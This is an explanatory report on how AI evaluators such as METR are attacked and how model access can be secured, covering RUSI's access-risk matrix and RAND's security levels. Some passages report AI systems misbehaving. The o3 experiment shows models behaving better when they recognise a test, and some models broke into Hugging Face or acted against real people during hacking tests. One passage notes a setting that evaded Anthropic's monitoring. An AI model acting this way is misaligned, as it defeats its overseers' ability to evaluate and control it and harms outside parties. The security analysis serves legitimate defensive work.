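METR had a good deal worth stealing that spring. It had access to four developers' internal models, and its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, also mentions non-public information such as how the companies used those models internally.

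The attackers used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses in everything METR had on the public internet. They tried to log in to METR's services with passwords leaked from other websites (credential stuffing) and sent phishing messages to staff. FIDO2 is a strong defence against both because METR's central login has no password to guess or steal.

They also scanned new services as soon as METR put them online and tried to obtain OAuth tokens. OAuth is a standard that lets one program act on a user's behalf in another without the user's password, so a stolen or wrongly issued token can bypass the login. Microsoft says the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard is also adept at abusing OAuth applications, which it uses to move through a victim's cloud systems and collect email.

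During the same period, METR accidentally let visitors query the database behind its public website, which hosts transcripts of its published tests. The queries could read data but not change it, and by default they returned only public data. But a bug allowed a visitor who knew how to exploit it to read unpublished data too.

The database was supposed to contain results from non-sensitive models only, but somebody had accidentally put some sensitive model data into it. As a result, the bug made secret transcripts reachable from the internet. METR hasn't disclosed which models they came from.

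An independent security researcher, not METR or Calif, found the flaw and reported it. METR took the query service offline and paid the researcher a bounty.

METR believes the attackers did not read the sensitive transcripts. They had tested the query service in passing, before METR learned of the campaign, but METR found no indication that they had discovered the bug. To get the transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, identify the sensitive records and download them, all without causing a single error message, which METR considers highly unlikely.

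METR took the service down with nearly everything else when it received the tip, but put it back up a few days later without noticing the bug, which gave the attackers another opportunity. They didn't try it again, though they probably would have if they had known that it led to secret transcripts.

This is good evidence about these attackers, who were noisy and automated, but weaker evidence about anyone else. A careful intruder might have tested the bug on a copy of METR's software first, if the faulty code was public, and then made only queries that worked. METR has since increased its logging of database queries, which suggests that its earlier logs were less complete than it would have liked. A skilled outsider could also have found the flaw, since the security researcher did. METR's explanation doesn't fully rule out that a spy took the transcripts, though none of this shows that one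 did.

METR's internal monitoring did little to uncover either problem in May. METR learned of the attackers from a tip and of the bug from the researcher who reported it. Otherwise, it might not have found either for some time.

### What METR changed

After the March theft, METR clarified its rules against putting its credentials or data on machines it does not own. It now requires a security review before a researcher puts an application on the public internet. It also extended its monitoring, reduced meaningless alerts and added spending alerts to keys where possible. After the May campaign, it moved its public websites into an environment separate from its internal systems and hired Calif to carry out more simulated attacks.

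METR has also made broader changes. As of 30 July 2026, it had hired a security lead and planned to add a full-time security engineer. It had shut down old infrastructure, made its credentials expire sooner, reduced people's permissions, installed more security software on laptops and servers, and begun monitoring API keys for unusual use.

The separate environment for public websites would probably be the most useful of these changes against a state that attacks over the internet. A state that used a zero-day to take over the public transcript viewer would be on a system that is not supposed to contain secrets. But somebody could still copy a sensitive transcript into the public environment by mistake, the kind of filing error that made the bug in May dangerous, and an intruder there could read it.

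Shutting down old systems is dull work but makes a real difference, as Midnight Blizzard's use of a forgotten test account suggests. Shorter-lived credentials force an intruder to keep stealing new ones, which gives METR more chances to notice. They are much less useful once a state controls an employee's laptop, because the state can then obtain new credentials whenever the employee does.

Spending alerts and checks for unusual key use would catch a thief who runs up $28,600 a day in charges, and probably most distillers. A spy who wanted to know what an unreleased model could do might send only twenty or thirty requests, which would cost almost nothing. To catch the spy, METR would have to match each request to a researcher who remembers making it.

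METR's *Web Viewer* describes a page on the platform that could help with this, although METR does not connect it with the theft. The page shows current rate limits and ranks usage by person, team and test. The figures for each person come from Middleman, so they would probably not have included the March thief's requests, which seem to have bypassed it.

The new rule against keeping METR's credentials on personal machines would have prevented the March theft if the researcher had obeyed it, but a rule can't stop a researcher in a hurry from breaking it. METR would be better protected if researchers couldn't obtain developers' keys at all, which Middleman already makes possible for most work.

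Few of the changes deal with attacks through suppliers, like the one on Mercor. METR relies on outside companies for its logins, private network and laptop security, and an intruder who controlled the login provider could create accounts that METR's systems would accept. The platform's documentation does describe how to contain one supplier's software, an optional component from the login company Okta that adds and removes user accounts. The component accepts no incoming connections, can connect out to only five destinations, and uses tokens that last five minutes. METR also checks the program against a known hash before installing it. Even so, METR warns that anyone who could create those tokens could give any person access to any group the component manages.

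METR's changes include no new measure specifically for the risks of recruited insiders or staff travel, although its project silos and approved laptops offer some protection. In *Chief Information Security Officer*, a job advertisement with a salary of $402,048 to $578,583, METR asks for experience in defending against insiders and "sophisticated, well-resourced adversaries". It writes that it expects increasingly heavy pressure from outside actors, and from AI agents inside its own systems, as information about frontier models becomes more valuable.

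The advertisement also reveals that some areas of security have no owner, and the one for a platform engineer mentions a backlog of known vulnerabilities. Most organisations have such gaps and backlogs, but a spy could also learn from the advertisements which security products METR uses. METR publishes its software and methods too, which lets a state look for flaws in the code at leisure but also lets independent researchers find and report them.

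Deleting data protects it even if a state gets past every other defence. METR lists short retention in its SOC 2 report as one of the methods it has used to protect developers' sensitive information. But by default its platform keeps a record of each user's requests indefinitely, and an administrator can set it to store the full text of requests and answers too. METR may need to keep some transcripts to check or defend a result.

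## RUSI's matrix of access types and security risks

METR designed its defences for its own work. In May 2026, the month of the second attack on METR, the think tank RUSI published a framework for evaluators and developers in general. In it, Hurel and colleagues list the types of access an evaluator may ask for, rate how much each would help an attacker, and propose controls. The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements, so the framework is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking of dangers.

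The report is based on three online workshops that RUSI's taskforce on secure access held between October and December 2025. The first covered how to think about the risks, the second which evaluations and types of access create them, and the third how to reduce them. Thirty-nine experts contributed, and taskforce members and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

Google sponsored the work. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists people from METR, Irregular, AVERI and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, among the members. The only members it identifies as a developer's employees worked for Google or Google DeepMind. Developers have an interest in how much access outsiders get, but the report doesn't seem slanted in Google's favour. It assigns most of the work to developers, and the first recommendation Hurel and colleagues list is that security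 concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluations.

The report covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and only evaluation companies and independent researchers. That appears to exclude government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, although they hold much of the same material.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank that had also convened closed-door meetings of developers and researchers, drew up a similar matrix before RUSI did. IST's *How Does Access Impact Risk?* sets categories of risk against increasing access to a model. It covers the effects on society as more people get that access, whereas RUSI's matrix covers the access a developer deliberately gives to a chosen evaluator.

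### Seven risks and one outcome

Hurel and colleagues sort the risks into seven categories and illustrate each with a real case.

| Risk | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An attacker gets a working copy of the model, by taking the weights or by distillation | OpenAI's allegation in 2025 that DeepSeek had distilled its models |
| Capability reconstruction | An attacker learns enough about how the developer made the model to build a similar one | Linwei Ding's theft of documents from Google |
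| Model manipulation | An attacker alters the model, for example by inserting a backdoor or removing safety controls | WormGPT, a tool for criminals built on an open model |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An attacker gets around the safety controls without altering the model | EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data |
| Credential compromise | An attacker obtains an evaluator's credentials and uses them | The theft of login tokens from the chatbot Drift |
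| Accidental exposure | Somebody reveals sensitive information by mistake | The leak of Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 |
| Access persistence | Access continues after the approved period and an attacker uses it | A contractor's folder of guidance for training Anthropic's models, left open to anyone |

Manipulation lasts longer than a jailbreak, whose effect ends with the session, because every later user gets the altered model. Credential compromise and access persistence are means to other goals, and an attacker can use them to reach anything the credential gives access to.

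The report treats weaponisation as a possible outcome of the other risks. Weaponisation means using a model's abilities to do real harm, with or without permission to use the model. In the report's example, a criminal used Claude's programming tool to automate reconnaissance, password theft and network intrusion, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations.

Most of the examples are only loosely related to evaluation. WormGPT's maker didn't need to exploit anyone's access because anyone could download the model it was built on. The open folder was a configuration mistake, and there is no evidence that anyone misused it, so the report has no real case of an attacker using expired access.

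LLaMA comes closest, since Meta had given it to approved outside researchers before the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues classify the leak as accidental exposure, but it could equally count as theft by an insider, because people rarely upload a model to BitTorrent by accident. The two attacks on METR would have made better examples, but METR didn't disclose them until August.

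### How to read the matrix

Each row of the matrix is a type of access and each column is a risk or weaponisation. HIGH means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. MED means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism, and LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash below means the report considers the risk not applicable.

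| Type of access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manip-ulation | Jailbreak | Weapon-isation | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Persist-ence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries: prompts, answers, chain of thought | MED | LOW | – | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | MED |
| Reading internals: activations, weights, architecture | HIGH | MED | – | MED | MED | HIGH | MED | – |
| Writing to internals: fine-tuning, changing activations or safety controls | MED | – | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | MED | MED | HIGH |
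| Configuration: system prompts, settings | – | – | LOW | MED | – | MED | MED | MED |
| Training data | – | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | HIGH | MED | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | HIGH | MED | – |
| Environment and scaffolding: tools, network access, login tokens | – | – | – | MED | – | – | – | HIGH |
| Computing infrastructure | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | MED | MED | HIGH | HIGH |

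The report defines these "severity" ratings by how much the access contributes to an attack. They don't measure how likely the attack is or how much harm it would do, so a developer would have to estimate both separately.

In the matrix, write access to internals is the riskiest type, with four of the 13 HIGH ratings, because it lets an attacker tamper with the model's behaviour directly. Every type of access carries some risk. Even plain queries allow distillation, and an attacker can use them to explore a system before attempting a more ambitious attack.

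Hurel and colleagues also conclude that stolen credentials and lingering access make the other threats worse at every level. A thief with an evaluator's login can do whatever the evaluator could. They therefore regard managing credentials and revoking access as core protections for any evaluation, including one that uses only an API.

### An example: reading activations and weights

A model may behave well in an evaluation only because it has recognised the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, describes an experiment on this with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed the passages of o3's reasoning in which it considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate run they inserted such passages, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

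A model may also recognise a test without saying so in its output. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the model's text. An evaluator with access only to the text would have missed most of this awareness.

When an evaluator asks a developer for read access to a model's activations and weights, the developer finds the second row of the matrix and looks up the controls for each risk that applies.

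| Risk and rating | Technical controls (developer) | Procedural controls | Contractual controls (joint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, HIGH | Secure enclave for the weights; environment that allows no export; watermarked outputs | Joint: access limited to the evaluation; logged sessions; staff screening; rules for storing transcripts | Protection of intellectual property; destruction of data |
| Reconstruction, MED | Compartmentalised architecture; interface limited to the task; privacy protection for training data | Developer: need-to-know approval; review of query patterns | Ban on collecting data for distillation; non-compete clause |
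| Jailbreak, MED | Fine-tuning only in a sandbox; restricted access to components of safety training | Joint: agreed procedure for disclosing flaws; time-limited testing | Responsible disclosure agreement |
| Weaponisation, MED | Tiers of access by clearance or scope | Joint: vetting of evaluators; structured disclosure of dangerous abilities | Deadline in hours for reporting dangerous abilities; legal protection for good-faith research |
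| Accidental exposure, HIGH | Secure enclave; tools that stop data leaving; secure handling environment | Joint: training; plan for unexpected discoveries; shared security standard | Duty to report incidents; joint security standards |
| Credential compromise, MED | Extra login steps; hardware keys; least privilege | Joint: training; monitoring for odd behaviour; shared security standard | Duty to report breaches; check of the evaluator's security before access |

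The developer might keep the weights in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, and run the evaluator's analysis there. The evaluator's staff would log in with hardware keys, and only approved results would leave the environment. Both sides would review the logs, and the contract would require the evaluator to delete what it no longer needed.

The report arranges controls by risk, so some controls in the table don't suit this request. For example, the entry for theft includes watermarking the model's outputs. That may help to trace distillation, but somebody who has stolen the weights can usually run the model without adding the watermark. The matrix also doesn't rate the risks with the controls in place, so the developer can't tell from it how much risk would remain.

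The developer's best first step may be to ask whether the evaluator needs the weights. Apollo Research asks for activations, which an evaluator can study without receiving the weights. But the matrix has a single row for read access to weights and activations, so an evaluator that dropped its request for weights would still get a HIGH rating for theft.

Another request from Apollo shows the same problem with write access. Apollo wants "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let an evaluator suppress the activation patterns that represent being in a test. Hurel and colleagues count changing activations as write access, which has the worst ratings. But this kind of steering changes only the computations in progress, not the stored model, so by the report's own distinction it is closer to a jailbreak than to manipulation. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model also leaves other users unaffected.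 The HIGH rating for manipulation makes sense mainly when an evaluator's changes could reach a model that other people use.

The table of controls has no entry for manipulation, even though the risk is rated HIGH for the most dangerous type of access. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which the table lists under jailbreaks, would help. A developer could also keep evaluators' copies separate from the production system and compare the weights with a trusted hash before release.

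### Who is responsible for each control

Hurel and colleagues assign responsibility for 21 groups of controls. Developers alone are responsible for eight, including all the technical ones, and share the other 13 with evaluators. Evaluators are not solely responsible for any group, although the report's summary says that some responsibilities fall to them.

It makes sense for the developer to build the enclave and limit the interface, since it owns both. But the key stolen from METR in March was on a researcher's own machine, and the developer couldn't have repaired a login page it didn't know about. Only the evaluator can keep credentials off personal machines, update its laptops and control who reads its transcripts. If the contract assigns such tasks to both sides, each may assume the other is doing them.

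A clearer division would assign each task to one party. For example, the developer could issue an API key that expires, works only for the agreed model and triggers an alert at a set level of spending. The evaluator would keep the key in a central proxy and give its staff temporary tokens, as METR does for most of its work. The evaluator would also compare the developer's usage records with its own each week.

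RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, an account of an event on 12 May, mentions segregation of duties as another control, which means splitting a sensitive action between two people so that neither can complete it alone. For example, one employee might request a copy of some transcripts and a colleague approve the request. This would help against an insider recruited by a foreign state, a threat the report's table addresses mostly with screening and logs.

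### Least privilege and time limits

The controls are based on principles that cybersecurity specialists have used for decades. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions that its task requires. Need-to-know applies the same limit to information, and data minimisation limits what an evaluator requests and keeps. Time-limited access ends on a set date unless somebody renews it. "Assume breach" means designing a system as if an intruder were already inside, so that one stolen password doesn't give access to everything.

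Least privilege limits what a thief can access, and time limits restrict how long that access lasts. Neither can recover what the thief has already copied, so for model weights a ban on export matters more than an expiry date.

Strict access limits can also weaken an evaluation, because evaluators can't always know beforehand what they will need. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one software setting could cause the company to misclassify an AI agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator with access only to the monitor would probably have missed it.

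*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about the length of access. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI agreed to further visits so that the evaluators could clear up questions, and they spent six days there in total. If their access had expired and could not be extended, they would have had to publish a weaker report.

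The RUSI paper proposes agreeing in advance on how an evaluator can request more access. The developer would grant the request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share. This is a sensible compromise, though a developer that approves requests too quickly may expose something before arranging safeguards.

Time limits are harder to apply to the continuous access that Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators, because their assignments have no end date. Their credentials can still expire daily, and someone can review each person's permissions monthly.

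### How far to trust the ratings

Hurel and colleagues drew on research, public incidents and the experts' advice. They don't explain how they turned the views of 39 people into a single rating for each cell, or where those people disagreed. They cite studies for some ratings but none for others, including the HIGH for accidental exposure through read access.

A few ratings seem inconsistent with the report's definitions. The report counts distillation as theft and rates queries MED for theft. But nobody can distil a closed model without querying it, and HIGH is supposed to mean that the attack requires that type of access. The MED may be a compromise between distillation, which depends on queries, and stealing weights, which queries do little to help. Anyone using the matrix to protect a model from distillation should treat that cell as HIGH.

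The dashes are even less reliable. One marks access persistence as not applicable to reading internals, though a former evaluator who can still read the weights can also copy them. Another marks credential compromise as not applicable to the environment and scaffolding, though this type of access includes login tokens and the report elsewhere lists credential compromise among its risks. These dashes look like drafting oversights.

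The number of access types also varies. The summary gives six, other passages give seven, and the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. This is a minor problem, but a developer and an evaluator who want to use the matrix in a contract should list the access types they mean.

A more serious problem is that the ratings don't account for what ordinary customers can already do. The matrix rates queries HIGH for jailbreaks, but anyone with a subscription can try to jailbreak a released model. Evaluators' queries add risk mainly when a model is unreleased or has fewer safeguards, and the matrix doesn't rate those cases separately. METR's data classes make that distinction.

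Of the incidents at METR, the stolen key falls under queries and credential compromise, which the matrix rates MED, and the database bug falls under evaluation data and accidental exposure, which it rates HIGH. But the thief used the key to run up $600,000 of usage, while METR believes that the attackers never read the transcripts that the bug exposed. Two incidents can't refute the ratings, which don't measure losses, but they suggest caution in using the matrix to decide which problem to fix first.

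For evaluators worried about states, the matrix's most important omission is the attacker's strength. The report names state-sponsored groups as likely attackers for every risk except accidental exposure, usually alongside criminals. One of its diagrams has an axis for attackers' sophistication, but the ratings in the matrix don't vary by attacker. The controls don't either, though an expiring credential can stop a hobbyist with an old login but not a state that controls an employee's laptop. An evaluator therefore can't use the matrix to work out how strong a control has to be.

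The RUSI paper also does not estimate what the controls would cost or report any tests of them. For instance, it recommends checking an evaluator's security before granting access, but does not specify who would pay or what would count as a pass. A large evaluator could probably afford this, but a university group with one machine-learning researcher and a grant might have to give up on getting access.

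Hurel and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive", expect users to adapt them to their context, and want them reviewed regularly as evidence accumulates. That is a fair defence of a first version, and it would be unreasonable to expect loss statistics from such a young field. But it doesn't excuse the inconsistencies, which they could have fixed without new evidence.

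### People and misbehaving models

Every type of access in the matrix involves a model, its data or the machines it runs on. The matrix has no row for evaluators who work in a developer's offices, where they may also get to interview staff, attend meetings and read internal messages. In March 2026, two months before the report came out, Anthropic let a METR employee work in its offices, the first arrangement of its kind at a frontier developer. An evaluator on site may overhear something unrelated to the assessment, and an employee may reveal more in conversation than in a document.

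Charnock and colleagues cite RUSI's analysis of what attackers could do with compromised access as a reason to bring evaluators on site. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, whereas an embedded one can use the developer's laptop in a supervised room. They point to the European Central Bank, whose inspectors work at individual workstations in a lockable room and have read-only access to the inspected bank's systems.

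On-site work would have prevented a theft like that of METR's key, provided the credentials never left the building. It offers less protection against insiders. A state that recruited an embedded evaluator could learn more than one that recruited a remote tester, without the evaluator having to touch a computer. The paper suggests vetting, supervision, and a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor, but a waiting period wouldn't deter a spy who didn't plan to change jobs.

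The report also largely sets aside harm that a model causes without an outside attacker. This limit looks less reasonable now than it did in May, because several models have since attacked real systems during tests, including those that broke into Hugging Face. In a hacking test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), AI agents took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened control of the agents' internet access and introduced real-time monitoring.

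Some defences work against both intruders and the model under test. An agent that can reach the evaluator's credentials can misuse them much as a thief could, so least privilege should apply to the model as well as the staff. But an evaluator using RUSI's matrix would rate the environment and scaffolding only for jailbreaks and lingering access, and might overlook what the model itself could do there.

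### Shared governance and the response since May

Hurel and colleagues found no international standard for giving evaluators access, so each developer negotiates its own terms. They propose that developers, evaluators and governments first agree on names for the levels of access and on which evaluations need which level. This would help because the schemes differ on which level includes the raw chain of thought. The same groups would then write standards for granting, securing, monitoring and revoking access, with more involvement from cybersecurity specialists.

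In the final part of the proposal, developers and evaluators would collect data on which threats materialise and which controls work, and revise the matrix accordingly. They would also share information about incidents, perhaps through a body like the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, in which technology companies coordinate their response to terrorist content. METR's account of its two attacks is the sort of evidence they would need, but few organisations will disclose something so embarrassing unless others do the same.

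The report lists forums that could take up the work, but doesn't put anyone in charge or set a timetable. Some of the forums have started on related tasks. The Frontier Model Forum had already described its members' practices for secure outside assessments in 2025. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write a standard for the AI Evaluator Forum and has adopted it, though the principles it emphasises are independence and transparency.

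RUSI reports that participants at the event on 12 May agreed that API access was no longer enough to evaluate the most advanced models. They prioritised a shared framework over a definitive regulatory model and wanted non-Western institutions to take part.

Press coverage overstated the report's findings. The headline of Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* adds that state-sponsored hackers can exploit those gaps. Hurel and colleagues didn't inspect any evaluator's defences, so they couldn't have found actual gaps in them. They found a lack of common rules, which makes gaps likely.

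In June, Hurel applied the same principles to governments, which the report had left out. An executive order had just set up a voluntary scheme for the US government to preview models above a classified threshold before release. In RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, she asks whether the order's thirty days of access are the minimum needed for a security review or "simply the period that proved negotiable". She also asks whether the access covers only the ability under review, and whether a developer could revoke it. These questions matter because a government's copy of an unreleased model's test results would interest a foreign state at least as much as an evaluator's copy would.

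Hurel concedes that standards bodies usually move more slowly than governments acting in the name of national security. She suggests agreeing on a basic vocabulary and published criteria now and leaving formal standards for later. She described the rules on access at the time as fragmented and ad hoc.

Two months later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported a solid academic consensus that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access with limited loss of security. It also noted a gap between the infrastructure that is possible and what developers and evaluators use. None of these later publications reports that a developer has adopted RUSI's matrix.

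## Security Levels 1 to 5: what it takes to stop a state

RUSI's matrix does not account for how strong an attacker is. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), published two years earlier, does. It sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines five Security Levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class that a system can likely keep out. On this scale, SL3 is enough to stop criminal gangs, but a system needs SL4 or SL5 to stop a state that makes a serious effort to get in.

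RAND wrote the scale for developers protecting model weights. The scale leaves out sabotage and the theft of training data, source code and model designs. Evaluators mostly hold API keys, transcripts and confidential documents, so they can use RAND's classes of attacker unchanged but have to adapt the defences. Irregular's web page about the study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, lists the company's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as a co-author, so the scale comes partly from an evaluator.

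### Five classes of attacker

| Class of operation | Typical attackers | Level that can likely stop it | Some of what that level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random | SL1 | A second login step, least privilege, regular updates |
| OC2, professional and opportunistic | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2 | Hardware login keys, weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting bugs |
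| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| OC4, standard operations of leading states | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, some able to run over 100 such operations a year | SL4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
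| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | The handful of operations these states care about most | SL5 | A completely isolated network, protection like that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations, and one state can run operations in several classes. Ordinary criminals could have made the imitation login pages that the GRU used against WADA. An evaluator at SL2 would therefore stop some attacks by states, though probably not an agency that kept trying with better methods.

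To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior employees of frontier AI companies. Experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack method was for each class of attacker, assuming the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND then generally placed the defence against a method in the lowest level whose attackers could use that method. For instance, protection against eavesdropping on the machines that store the weights first appears at SL4.

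The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The advice for the lower levels is therefore fairly solid, but the advice for SL4 and SL5 is closer to informed guesses.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND found 38 ways to steal model weights and grouped them into nine categories. Most of the incidents at evaluators and inspection bodies fit the same categories, though none involved weights.

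| Family | Example from RAND's list | Comparable incident |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software that lacks the latest fixes | The webshell on CISA's Ivanti device |
| Compromising existing credentials | Tricking people into giving up passwords | The phishing of WADA's staff |
| Undermining the access control system | A flaw in the code that checks logins | The METR researcher's login page |
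| Bypassing the main defences | A less secure copy of sensitive data | Secret transcripts in METR's public database |
| AI-specific attacks | Distillation | The Chinese companies' campaigns against Claude |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | The GRU's antenna beside the OPCW |
| Unauthorised physical access | Planting a device, or an armed break-in | None public at an AI evaluator |
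| Supply chain attacks | Malicious code in a program the victim uses | The theft from Mercor through LiteLLM |
| Human intelligence | Bribing an employee or placing a job candidate | None public at an AI evaluator |

A thief needs only one route that works, so extra spending to stop one family of attacks can't make up for neglecting another. An evaluator with excellent login security is still exposed if a bribed employee can export the transcripts.

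Eight of the 38 routes are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that plans only for criminals may never have considered them. RAND also warns against judging safety by the price of an attack. The zero-day prices Chris Canal quoted are what a new buyer would pay, but a state that already has a zero-day can reuse it at little extra cost.

Higher levels require different kinds of defence. SL2 is mostly ordinary good practice applied everywhere, and it doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3 the defender assumes an attacker already has unexpected access, so they reduce the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4 the defender no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points.

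### The SL5 Standard

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025 and belongs to the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), is trying to make it possible. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

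The task force published the first version of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The standard assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation. Contributors, who don't necessarily endorse the whole document, included OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and Irregular's chief technology officer.

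The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare. A developer can't easily add shielding to a finished building, and chip makers need years to design new security features. The task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to.

At SL5 a developer would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Within that network, the weights would stay in "weight enclaves" that run only software the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Each enclave would occupy a single site and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several distant sites.

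The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They would have shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking double doors to stop anyone from slipping in behind an employee, and normally no windows. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter without an escort, and at least two of them would have to be present.

A processor would have to protect the weights even from the computer it is installed in. Current chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, depends on a protected area in the host computer's main processor, and commercial chip makers don't design against physical attacks.

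Thiergart and colleagues leave large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. They also concede that nobody can yet reliably detect hostile content hidden in data that a developer imports.

SL5 would also make outside testing harder. Researchers who study a model's internals would have to work inside an enclave, where the draft bans interactive programming. Much of this research involves changing a line of code and immediately running it again, which evaluators could not do because the developer would first have to test and sign each new version.

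The developer would also screen everything that a model might read, including evaluation data, for poisoning and jailbreak attempts. This screen should catch an evaluator's collection of jailbreak prompts, so somebody would have to review the collection and let it through. A later version of the standard could include a separate procedure for evaluators.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) proposes reaching SL5 with facilities that do much less. They would run only finished models, with fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access.

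The design partitions the system so that an intruder who gets into one part can't simply move to the next. It also uses data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A typical diode uses an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a sensor at the other, so malicious software at the sensor end can't send anything back through it. A useful model must receive questions and return answers, so diodes can't block all outgoing data, but they let engineers control each direction separately.

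RAND recommends formal methods for critical components. Engineers write a precise specification and prove mathematically that the design meets it for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. These proofs quickly become impractical as a design grows, which is a good reason to keep features minimal, as RAND insists. They also can't protect against attacks that the specification doesn't account for.

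RAND believes a builder could start on the centre now with proven technology. This differs considerably from its 2024 view of SL5, largely because the centre is limited in what it can do. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Evaluators could probably run a fixed set of questions there, but fine-tuning or inspecting the model would conflict with the centre's fixed software.

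### Drafts for SL3 and for data centres

A detailed standard for SL3 would be more useful to most evaluators than one for SL5. Jair Aguirre of RAND gave a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" at a July workshop, according to the agenda from NIST (2026), the American standards agency. RAND does not appear to have published the standard. Until it does, evaluators have to rely on the 2024 list of measures, which RAND never intended as a complete standard.

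NIST also published a draft that month, SP 800-239, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) adapts NIST's guidance on scientific supercomputers and divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, outside access and management. The access zone is more exposed than a supercomputer's because it answers requests from customers. A gateway there directs each request, counts tokens and applies usage limits, and a high-security centre can also limit how fast data enters and leaves. METR's proxy does some of this on a small scale.

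The draft also warns about attackers who break out of an isolated container into the host computer or a neighbouring workload's memory. This is a risk for any evaluator that runs code written by untested models on rented machines. But Guo and Tomlinson leave buildings, power, cooling, suppliers and staff to separate work, so an organisation that followed all their advice could still be open to several of RAND's nine families of attack. The public comment period ended on 25 September.

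Most of this work assumes a large developer with a data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* reviews existing standards, including SOC 2, for data centres that one company owns and uses alone to train frontier models. The foundation chose this case to keep the problem manageable, and expects other kinds of ownership and use to make it much more complicated. An evaluator that rents cloud machines to test several companies' models is one of these more complicated cases.

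### Where leading developers stand

No leading developer has publicly shown that it meets SL4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) includes Anthropic's objection that RAND carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. This seriously limits the assessments, because an outsider can't easily check measures such as the number of employees who can reach the weights.

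Anthropic's own assessment is not much more favourable. According to Faisal, the company wrote in an August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard.

OpenAI has provided less information to compare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) found that OpenAI's safety framework did not specify security controls in terms of standards such as RAND's levels.

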